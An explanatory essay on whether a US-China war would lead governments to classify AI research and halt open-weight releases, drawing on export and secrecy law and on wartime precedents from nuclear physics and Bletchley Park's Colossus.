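# Wartime classification of AI research: would open publication and open weights end, and would that slow AI?

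## How AI knowledge spreads and how governments can restrict it

Nearly all of today's artificial intelligence is based on machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The field developed openly. Researchers post their results online, often before peer review, present them at international conferences, and in many cases release their code. Some developers, many of them Chinese, let anyone download their finished systems. A few American companies own the most capable systems and keep most of the details private.

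An open war between the United States and China would give both governments a reason to stop the spread of AI knowledge. It is unclear whether they would make results secret, halt the release of downloadable models and close conferences to foreigners, or whether doing so would slow the field or speed it up. Such restrictions could slow research because scientists build on each other's work. But wartime governments have also gathered scattered scientists into single projects that moved very fast.

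Nuclear physics is the usual precedent. Physicists began withholding papers before any government told them to, as Mark and Scher recount in *Governing AI R&D* (2025), and the Atomic Energy Act later let the United States keep nuclear research secret by law. Mark and Scher offer that Act as a model for AI. The comparison is loose in one respect, because a trained AI system is a file that anyone who gets hold of it can copy. Training an advanced system does take an enormous plant, but making a bomb took physics and enormous plants that nobody could copy.

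### Papers, weights, people and conferences

AI knowledge spreads through papers and code, finished models, people who change jobs, and conferences. Each channel conveys some knowledge that the others don't, and a government that closes one leaves the others open.

Open publication means releasing research results, in papers, preprints or code, to anyone who wants them. Published work can explain what the researchers tried, why it worked and how to do it again. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) say researchers can choose how much to disclose, from basic insights through detailed results, code and datasets to trained networks and easy-to-use tools. Almost anyone can use a tool, including beginners who could do little with a bare insight. They add that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but could not have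 made it themselves. A top Chinese laboratory may well be able to make the same findings itself, in which case American secrecy would often delay it by the time it takes to do so.

Rivals can learn from an announcement alone that an effort is worthwhile. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives two cases. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several laboratories released their own within months, sometimes using several times less computing power. Classifying every paper would not stop rivals from catching up in this way as long as companies kept selling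 the products.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. The closed frontier consists of the most capable models whose developers keep the weights private. Weights give the recipient a working system but little information about how to build the next one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that many developers who call a release "open" hold back the training data or the full code, and that nobody can rebuild the model from scratch without those. Users can still retrain the model cheaply for their own purposes, and the developer can never recall it. A release freeze, meaning a halt to new open-weight releases, would leave every copy already downloaded in use.

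Developers can also copy some of a closed model's ability by collecting its outputs and training a weaker model on them, a method called distillation. Epoch AI compares versions of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The original, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs scored 62.1%, and a 7-billion-parameter one scored 49.1%. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of distilling from its Claude models. Distillation requires only access to a model's answers, so a ban on open weights would not limit it unless the government also restricted who may use closed models.

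Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Someone who knows which experiments failed at a former employer can save a new one much of that spending. Epoch AI notes that researchers move in both directions, leaving OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral and leaving universities for the companies with the most computers. These moves can spread only so much knowledge, since each person can work in only one place at a time, but it is hard to spread that knowledge any other way.

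Conferences bring together people who do not work together. A reader can ask an author about attempts the paper left out, hear which of the year's results other groups have repeated, and perhaps find a job. Conferences are also the easiest channel for a government to close, because foreigners need visas to attend.

### Classification, export control, secrecy orders and voluntary restraint

Classification is a government's legal designation of information as secret, with penalties for disclosing it. In the United States, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules. Officials may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it, and only if they can describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security. They may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security. They may classify government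 tests. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), the White House ordered agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI's cyber capabilities, and an official who leaked the measurements would risk prosecution. The 2009 order does not cover a training method that a company invents with its own money unless the government gains control of the information, for instance through a contract.

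Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law to classify AI research more widely. Courts would treat that law as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it is published, and would presume it unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher also think free-speech law probably protects training algorithms, which people write, read and argue about, but probably not weights, which are machine instructions that no human can read. If they are right, the government could more easily ban the release of a model than the release of a paper explaining how to make one.

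An export control requires a licence before goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreigners, but it doesn't make anything secret at home. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that required licences for sending the weights of certain advanced closed models abroad. The rule exempted open-weight models, as the law firm Jenner & Block notes in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Four months later, under a new president, the department told its staff not to enforce the rule. It was still in the regulations a year after that, according to a 2026 decision by GAO, Congress's audit office, titled *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*.

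The same law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. Suppose an engineer in San Francisco explains a controlled, unpublished technique to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. Their employer may need a licence, as if it had sent the technique to China. It does not need one if the colleague is a lawful permanent resident. BIS's *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items*, a guide for laboratories, lists conversation, looking at equipment and the use of personal expertise among the ways technology can pass from one person to another.

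Export law, however, does not cover research that its authors intend to publish. Under BIS's regulation *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, a result can become subject to control once its owner decides to keep it proprietary. A company that keeps a method secret can therefore take on legal duties it would have avoided by publishing. A government that wanted to use export law to keep American papers from Chinese laboratories would first have to narrow this exemption. That would have some precedent, since BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* list published encryption code as material the exemption does not cover.

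A government secrecy order forbids an inventor to disclose or patent an invention. Suppose an inventor with no government funding applies for a patent on a faster chip for training AI. The patent office may show the application to defence agencies, and if one of them judges that disclosure would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the order normally lasts a year, and the office can renew it. An order in force during a war lasts until a year after the fighting stops.

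The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 of these orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024, and 356 new ones that year, up from 125 the year before. None of the 356 was imposed on a private inventor in the sense of the example. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported that most orders concern inventions the government helped to develop. The orders have a weakness when applied to AI, because the procedure starts with a patent application, so a laboratory that posts its method online or keeps it as a trade secret never triggers it.

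Developers can withhold research voluntarily, without any law. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It then released the model in stages. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding back was futile. Voluntary restraint binds only the people who agree with it, but it can start before any law is passed, as it did among the nuclear physicists.

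### Lost diffusion, gained pooling and three ways to measure the result

All of these restrictions reduce diffusion, the spread of ideas and methods from the group that found them to others. Laboratories then repeat each other's experiments, including the failed ones, and mistakes last longer because fewer people check the work. But diffusion is hard to stop completely. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, describes a recurring cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others reverse-engineer what it did, copy it and close the gap. Secrecy lengthens that cycle, but nobody can estimate by how much from peacetime experience.

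The opposite effect is pooling, in which separate groups join one effort and share their results. America's leading AI companies now guard their methods from one another and presumably duplicate a good deal of work. A wartime project could give all their researchers the same results and computers. How much it gained would depend on compartmentalisation, the practice of limiting each person in a secret project to the information their own task requires. This reduces what a spy can learn, but it also restricts the sharing that pooling makes possible.

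Epoch AI considers computing power the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and doubts that a company with a tenth as much of it can catch up by copying other people's ideas. If so, a pooled project might gain as much from merging data centres as from sharing ideas, and losing outside papers would hurt it less than it would hurt a small laboratory. It would still lose something, because the big companies follow the academic literature and copy from poorer rivals that publish.

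Whether secrecy "slows AI" depends on whether one means the speed of the leading project, the speed of the whole field, or the gap between rivals. These can move in different directions, as a hypothetical example shows. An American project and a Chinese one each make twelve units of progress a year, and the American one is four units ahead. When war begins, pooling raises the American project's yearly progress to fourteen units, the loss of American papers and products cuts the Chinese project's to nine, and universities and small companies, which had also contributed, nearly stop. After a year, the American project is further along than it would have been in peacetime and its lead has grown from four units to nine, but the field as a whole has produced less.

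If heavy compartmentalisation instead holds the American project to ten units, the project too advances more slowly than in peacetime, but its lead still grows from four units to five. A government at war might well consider that a success. Someone hoping for new medicines would not, and someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast to be safe might welcome the slowdown but worry about the secrecy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also treated the pace of progress and the closeness of the race separately in his analysis of openness in AI development.

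The gap between leading AI models and their followers can be measured backward or forward in time. The lag of open-weight models is a backward-looking measure: the time since closed models first reached the level of today's best open-weight model. Epoch AI put it at four months on average between January and May 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 contrasts this with a forward-looking gap, the time a follower will need to reach the level of today's leader. The two may be close in steady conditions. On the first day of a wartime clampdown, the lag would still be four months, but a developer that had just lost its supply of papers, products and recruits could need much longer to reach the leader's current level.

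### Who would notice a wartime rule

Leading companies already withhold their weights and many of their methods, so a wartime rule would change less for them than for universities and open-weight developers. Academics make their careers by publishing, and much of their work is legal to share with foreigners only because they publish it. An open-weight developer's product is the model it releases. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported signs that two of these developers, Alibaba and Meta, were already moving towards closed models. Baidu had moved towards open models, citing DeepSeek's success with them. AI developers based outside the United States and China would answer first to their own governments and might keep publishing.

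Classification would change some things even at companies that already keep their research secret. Their secrecy rests on contracts and commercial interest, and critics doubt that it would keep out a foreign intelligence service. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, thinks it very likely that Chinese services are already targeting American AI laboratories, and calls the country's most advanced research critically vulnerable to theft. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, treats the laboratories' secrets as comparable to the blueprints of the B-21 bomber. The EFF, a civil liberties group, warned in 2024 that the state might require companies, under penalty of law, to keep their algorithms secret. Company secrecy leaves staff fairly free to change jobs, and classification would affect them mostly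 by restricting who can work where. An engineer who can now resign and join a competitor might need permission, and a colleague with a Chinese passport might lose access to the work.

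## Nuclear physics: from withheld papers in 1939 to the Atomic Energy Act

In January 1939 news reached New York that a uranium nucleus can split in two when hit by a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, had been worrying about something like this for more than five years. If each split, or fission, released two or more neutrons, those could split other nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Although no one yet knew whether a chain reaction would work, Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject.

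### The agreement that failed in 1939

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs what happened next from private papers and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered Szilard's first appeal for secrecy with "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on the same problem. In his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he wanted physicists in England, France and America to discuss the matter privately, and to publish nothing if fission released neutrons. He told Joliot-Curie that a cable might follow, but for weeks none did. Fermi wrote to Paris two days after Szilard and didn't mention secrecy. The French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

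By then the Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but said he would go along with the majority.

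Szilard's friends then cabled Paris with a plan to delay publication rather than ban it. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, and the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would get the results in manuscript. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts. The editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important physics paper in the United States, also agreed.

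Joliot-Curie refused. He had little sympathy with secrecy in principle, and his group found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected copies of withheld papers passed around four countries to leak to Germany. An American news service had just reported, wrongly, that a laboratory in Washington had beaten them to their discovery. On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission.

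The true figure is about 2.5, so the French paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. It convinced many physicists that the danger was real. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union, and that Szilard's effort "failed disastrously".

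That may overstate the harm. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian stresses that physicists in several countries were pursuing the same lines of research and knew that a bomb was one possible use. The French experiment took ingenuity and a powerful radioactive source, so withholding the result might have delayed others by some months, but a delay of years seems unlikely. Two groups on different continents had detected the neutrons within weeks of each other, and chemists in Berlin had discovered fission itself.

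### Review by post in 1940

Szilard had been unable to stop scientists from publishing on fission, but the outbreak of war in September 1939 led those in Britain, France and Germany to stop. Americans continued to publish. Szilard asked the American government's new uranium committee to act, but the only response came at its April 1940 meeting, when an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

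Some physicists were already withholding their work voluntarily. Szilard had held back his calculations for a nuclear reactor, a device that sustains a controlled chain reaction. In May 1940 he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Then, in the *Physical Review* of 15 June, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley published the first step of the same process. Voluntary restraint depended on scientists recognizing which results were sensitive, and McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work with fission.

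Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a system that relied less on the authors' judgement. Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's account of the bomb project, that when journal editors doubted whether a paper on fission should appear, they sent it to Breit. He usually circulated it among the six members of a subcommittee and then told the editors what they had decided. (Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, Weart to around the beginning of June.) No law required this. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and a note on the authors' public spirit. Szilard had suggested going further and paying young physicists who gave up publications that would have made their names.

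Smyth calls the arrangement very successful. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one, for lack of new research that was not secret. But censorship was only part of the reason. War work absorbed most American physicists, and soon Breit's reviewers had almost no papers left to judge. A government that recruited a large share of its AI researchers for a war would likewise shrink the open literature, even if it classified no papers.

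### What Fermi's graphite secret achieved

Fermi's measurements of graphite are the usual example of successful secrecy. Slow neutrons are much better than fast ones at splitting the rare kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, so a reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which is made with a rare, heavy form of hydrogen. Heavy water was very scarce. Graphite was produced industrially, but nobody knew how many neutrons carbon absorbed.

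In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how likely a carbon nucleus is to capture a neutron. Their value, 3.0 millibarns, was low enough to make graphite promising. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the number, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, eventually took Szilard's side, and Fermi withheld the number.

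In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, working in Heidelberg, tested the purest graphite German industry made in quantity. They calculated a neutron absorption cross-section for carbon of 7.5 millibarns, give or take 1. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor could not run if the value was above 7.8. Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and the German project turned to heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thinks the course of the war might conceivably have changed if Fermi had published. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor projects, also blames an error by Bothe, who found that neutrons diffused about 35 centimetres through graphite when the correct figure was about 50.

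Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject much of this story. They translated the German reports and recalculated the results with modern data. Bothe did overestimate how many neutrons his graphite absorbed, by about a fifth, because he used a wrong figure for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Fermi used the same figure, and his result of 3.0 was close to the modern value of about 3.2 almost certainly by accident. When Manhattan Project physicists repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

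The larger difference was in the graphite. Boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million can ruin a moderator, and the German graphite contained more of it than any that Fermi considered. American manufacturers made graphite from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, and one company had found an exceptionally clean supply in Pennsylvania. Germany had imported American petroleum coke until January 1940, and its manufacturers later fell back on coke made from coal, which was in short supply for steelmaking. German army reviewers knew by February 1942 that boron had contaminated Bothe's sample, but they rejected graphite because they thought a purer form was practically impossible to make.

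Fermi's secret therefore seems to have mattered less than Weart supposed. A paper giving the value of 3.0 might have led Bothe to look for an impurity sooner, but Germany would still have lacked the coke. The Americans themselves needed far more than the number. The War Production Board took over the capacity of the largest graphite company, whose engineers ran their furnaces about 600°C hotter to drive off impurities and had workers' clothes washed in boron-free soap. Fermi's reactor in Chicago, the world's first, sustained a chain reaction on 2 December 1942.

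Germany's own secrecy may have harmed its project more than America's did. A few months after Bothe's experiment, Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found the boron. The army sent reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's findings directly. Park and colleagues calculate that, with those findings and a better scattering figure he later used, Bothe could have reached 5.0 millibarns, almost exactly the American value. American secrecy also misled scientists on the Allied side. Members of Joliot-Curie's group were still committed to heavy water when they fled to England in 1940, and the British followed their lead.

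### The missing papers and Moscow

In 1940 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov discovered with Konstantin Petrzhak that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by anything. He joined the air force after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, but kept looking for new uranium research whenever he could. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that articles on the subject, once regular in foreign journals, had disappeared. He inferred that the work had become secret and that other countries were trying to build a bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to his former supervisor Igor Kurchatov, to the government's science chief Sergei Kaftanov and to Stalin.

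Flyorov was right, and people often cite his story as proof that secrecy reveals the work it is meant to hide, but his letters may not have changed much. Kaftanov later recalled them as one of the essential reasons for the government's decision to start a bomb programme, but the nuclear museum's biography, *Georgy Flerov*, says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter addressed to him. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit intelligence reports with raising the Kremlin's interest.

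Spies had certainly given Moscow better evidence than the withheld papers did. In July 1941 a British committee of physicists concluded that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. Their report had reached Moscow by October, according to Holloway. The secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap, and the government was dealing with the German advance, so it did not act on the report. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, after news of German work reached him by another route.

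Soviet physicists had benefited from the open literature while it lasted. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, written in February 1941, proposed military work on atomic energy and cited recent research papers, most of them from abroad. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used a method from a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, to estimate that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of uranium. Peierls had wondered whether he should publish the paper, which appeared in a Cambridge journal. It probably helped Soviet physics more than what Flyorov learned from noticing that papers were missing.

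### The Manhattan Project and the limits of compartmentalisation

For more than a year American fission research was secret and small. Smyth counts sixteen approved projects by November 1941, worth about $300,000 in total. In December, after favourable reports from British and American scientists, the government decided to expand the work. The resulting bomb programme, which the army ran as the Manhattan Project, tested its first weapon in July 1945, a little over three and a half years later.

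Vannevar Bush, President Roosevelt's chief science organiser, guessed that a bomb would cost $400 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* puts the final cost at about $2 billion and points out that secrecy hid the overruns, since very few members of Congress knew what they were paying for. The Congressional Research Service (2009) converts the total to $22 billion in 2008 dollars. In its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of the country's economic output. It had roughly 125,000 workers at its peak, but turnover was high, and the National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* gives a total of more than 500,000 over five years.

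The speed of the American project owed much more to its factories than to its secrecy. About five-sixths of the project's money went to two sites, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington state, which produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for about 4%. The German project was just as secret, but it involved only about a thousand people, by one estimate that Holloway cites.

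The project's own security rules also stood in the way of pooling. General Leslie Groves, its military head, insisted on compartmentalisation. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, thought scientists could not solve closely connected problems that way, and held regular meetings where the scientific staff discussed the whole design. Groves tolerated this inside the laboratory but kept strict barriers between sites. The barriers could be dangerous. Staff storing enriched uranium at Oak Ridge did not know that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction, until physicists from Los Alamos told them.

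Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, gave a rare estimate of how much secrecy slowed the work. He supervised a group of technically trained soldiers who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. By his later account, they completed three problems in nine months, then nine in three months after he got permission to tell them about the bomb. His figures come from memory, and the group also improved its methods during the same period, but he believed they found those improvements because they finally understood the work.

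Openness inside the laboratory also carried a security risk. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, and Theodore Hall, a nineteen-year-old American, each passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union without knowing about the other. Fuchs told the Soviets that plutonium tends to split spontaneously, a serious problem for bomb designers which Soviet physicists could not have discovered because they had no plutonium to test. He also gave them a detailed description of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Stricter compartmentalisation might have reduced what he knew about other work, but the project could not have kept that bomb's design from him, because his job was to calculate how it would implode.

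### The Smyth Report and the Atomic Energy Act

In August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the War Department published a report by Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the project. It covered the basic physics, the organisation of the work and the methods of producing uranium and plutonium in general terms, but left out how to build the bomb. Groves wanted the report partly to limit what scientists could discuss to what it contained. Soviet publishers soon brought out a translation. Readers could learn from it which production methods had worked, though the Soviet project still tried all the main ones.

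Congress replaced wartime secrecy with a permanent system in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and a new legal category, "restricted data". This category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication would do no harm. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists. Ordinary classification does not normally cover private discoveries, but a new bomb design that a physicist worked out alone at home would be restricted data. The government relied on this doctrine in 1979, when it briefly stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

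The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined "restricted data" broadly enough to hold back civilian industry. The Act also gave the government a monopoly on the material that reactors need, and private companies could not own reactors until Congress rewrote the law in 1954.

The Atomic Energy Act also barred American officials from sharing restricted data with Britain and Canada, which ended the three countries' partnership under a 1943 agreement. A British report of 1941 had helped persuade Washington to build the bomb. Canada continued its research on heavy-water reactors and built no bomb. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos remembered much of what they had learned there, but they still had to repeat work the Americans had already done. Congress allowed close nuclear cooperation with Britain again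 in 1958.

### The Soviet bomb of 1949

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and much earlier than most American officials had expected. The design followed that of the Nagasaki bomb. Spies clearly saved the Soviet Union time. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without them, but more slowly. The country already had a strong group of nuclear physicists. According to TIME, a team of Rand researchers concluded from papers of 1939 and 1940 that Soviet work in the field had been as advanced as anyone's.

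The Soviets had much more trouble with materials. In August 1945, when Stalin made the bomb an urgent priority, his officials did not know where they would get enough uranium. Soviet scientists had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany that spring, which Kurchatov estimated saved them a year in building their first reactor. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the programme, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium and many of the rest in construction. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, but even with the American design he was two years late.

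Groves had hoped that control of uranium would slow the Soviet Union down. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled 90% of the world's uranium and thorium, another possible nuclear fuel. But uranium was more common than he thought. Once governments had a reason to search, they found it in many kinds of rock, and the Soviet Union eventually got all it needed.

The Soviet project also kept secrets from its own scientists. Kurchatov could not reveal that many of his ideas came from spies, so colleagues admired his intuition or assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. The government did not announce the 1949 test. Holloway notes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) that the world might not have learned of it if the United States had not just finished a system for detecting distant nuclear explosions.

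Stolen research could also mislead the project that received it. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon in which light nuclei fuse. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, wrote in 1952 that later American work had shown every important point of that programme to be wrong. Soviet physicists spent years on a similar design before giving it up in early 1954. They then found the approach that worked, about three years after the Americans. Holloway reports that Fuchs's information had not given them a workable design.

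### Fusion research before and after 1958

Fusion can in principle generate electricity as well as power weapons. In the early 1950s American, British and Soviet physicists began separate projects to hold a gas in a magnetic field while heating it until its nuclei fused. Governments kept the work secret partly because neutrons from a fusion reactor could make plutonium for bombs.

Kurchatov was the first to speak openly, in a 1956 lecture at Harwell, Britain's nuclear laboratory, about Soviet fusion research. In 1958 the United States and Britain declassified their own controlled fusion work, in time for a large conference in Geneva. The physicists who met there found that each country had paid to develop similar machines independently and had run into the same problem: the hot gas became unstable and escaped.

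Open criticism soon proved useful. In January 1958 British physicists announced that their ZETA machine was probably producing fusion. Within months they had to withdraw the claim, after further measurements showed that the neutrons came from another process. Ten years later Soviet scientists reported much better results from a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak, and many Western physicists did not believe them. In 1969 a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow, a visit that the secrecy rules of the early 1950s would have prevented. The team confirmed the temperature the Soviets had reported and convinced laboratories elsewhere to build tokamaks.

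Secrecy made physicists duplicate some of the early work on fusion, but it did not cause most of the delay. Progress remained slow for decades after 1958, despite open journals and a great deal of international cooperation, because controlling the hot gas was very hard.

### Which conditions would also hold for AI

Nuclear secrecy began before fission had any commercial use, so governments could take over the whole subject without closing a single business. Until August 1945 the project had one aim, a working bomb, and a test could show whether it had succeeded. A Manhattan Project for AI, which some people have proposed, would start with companies that already sell their models to the public for thousands of purposes. "Restricted data" would also be harder to define, because the same training method may improve both a translation program and a system for breaking into computers, and researchers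 who work on one may never think about the other. McMillan and Abelson overlooked a connection of this kind in a much smaller field.

Enforcement also depends on how many people are involved. Breit could run his system by post because a small group of physicists did nearly all the relevant work and a few editors saw it before publication. AI researchers can put a paper online without asking an editor. Closed frontier development is more like the physics of 1940 because only a few companies do it, and a government could reach all of them in an afternoon.

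AI most resembles early nuclear work in its dependence on scarce physical resources. Advanced chips and data centres limit who can train the most capable models, much as uranium and pure graphite once limited who could build a reactor. A rival that read every American paper on training methods would still need the computers, just as the Soviet Union still needed uranium after Fuchs had given it a bomb design. But Groves's mistake about uranium is a reason not to assume that a shortage of computers will last, since a rival at war would have a strong incentive to expand its own supply.

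The nuclear comparison does not hold once a model is finished, because a thief can copy the weights. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb in 1945 but needed four more years and an enormous workforce to build one. The nuclear record therefore supports guarding weights more strongly than it supports classifying papers.

Flyorov's method would also work less well today. When American physicists stopped publishing in 1940, the gap in the journals was informative because it was new. A foreign reader could learn little from the silence of AI companies that were already secretive. But if American universities suddenly stopped publishing on machine learning, readers in Beijing would notice within days.

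## Bletchley Park and the British computing industry

Colossus was the largest electronic machine that Britain's wartime codebreakers used. Britain kept it secret until 1975, thirty years after the United States published the Smyth Report on its atomic bomb. In *Britain must not repeat the treatment of Tommy Flowers*, a newspaper column about the lessons for AI, Richards (2026) argues that this secrecy stopped Britain from turning Colossus into a computer industry, while the Americans shared a comparable machine, ENIAC, and built one. If that is right, secrecy can make a country lose a technology it was the first to develop. But a British university ran the world's first modern computer in 1948, when Colossus was still secret.

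### What Colossus did

Hitler and the German high command sent their most important radio messages by teleprinter, a typewriter that transmits text. An attachment made by the Lorenz company enciphered each character as the operator typed it. Teleprinter code represents a character as five binary digits, and the Lorenz machine added a key digit to each one, giving 0 if the two digits matched and 1 if they differed. Twelve wheels generated the key. The receiving machine started with its wheels in the same positions, so it generated the same key, and adding that key a second time restored the original text.

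The British called this cipher Tunny. In January 1942 Bill Tutte worked out the structure of the Lorenz machine without having seen one. To read a message, the codebreakers still needed the starting position of every wheel.

*Colossus Origins and Originators* (Copeland, 2004) explains the method that Tutte found that November. Five of the wheels moved with every character, but five others sometimes stood still, repeating the digits they added. Tutte could therefore remove much of their effect by looking only at whether each digit differed from the one before it. He did this for both the message and the output of the first two regular wheels, then compared the results. When he had the right starting position, the two sequences agreed slightly more often than chance would predict. The two wheels had 41 and 31 positions, so there were 1,271 combinations to try, and each trial meant counting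 agreements through thousands of characters.

Nobody could do that routinely by hand. Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician working at Bletchley Park, the codebreakers' headquarters, set up a section to do it by machine. His first device, nicknamed Heath Robinson, compared two loops of paper tape, one carrying the message and the other the wheel patterns, but the tapes were hard to keep in step. Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the Post Office research station in Dollis Hill, London, replaced the second tape with circuits that generated the wheel patterns electronically. The resulting machine, Colossus, contained about 1,600 valves, the glass tubes that served as electronic switches before the transistor, and read 5,000 characters a second.

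The first Colossus reached Bletchley Park in January 1944. By March it was handling about 15 messages a day, compared with one a day for each Heath Robinson machine. Later models tested five starting positions at a time, so they could try all 1,271 positions on a 5,000-character message in a little over four minutes. Codebreakers then found the remaining wheel positions by hand and used a separate machine to decrypt the text. Ten Colossus machines were running by the end of the war.

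### Pooling and compartmentalisation at Bletchley Park

Haigh and Priestley (2020), in *Contextualizing Colossus*, attribute the success of Colossus to a partnership between the Post Office and Bletchley Park. The Post Office had factories and knew how to make electronic equipment that ran for years without attention, and Bletchley Park had mathematicians who could specify exactly what they needed. Haigh and Priestley found little support in the archives for the popular story that Flowers built Colossus with his own money after Bletchley Park turned him down. Newman backed the idea from March 1943. Churchill's chief military adviser had already told the Post Office to give the work on Tunny "every facility in the way of staff and materials", at a time when conscription was taking 8,500 of its 42,000 engineers.

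American codebreakers had less success with several similarly ambitious machines, in one case because of British secrecy. Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, spent a million dollars on a machine to attack Enigma, Germany's other main cipher. The machine accomplished little because the British were refusing to share their Enigma methods while Bell Labs designed it. After the two governments agreed to share, the National Cash Register Company built 121 machines that worked against Enigma.

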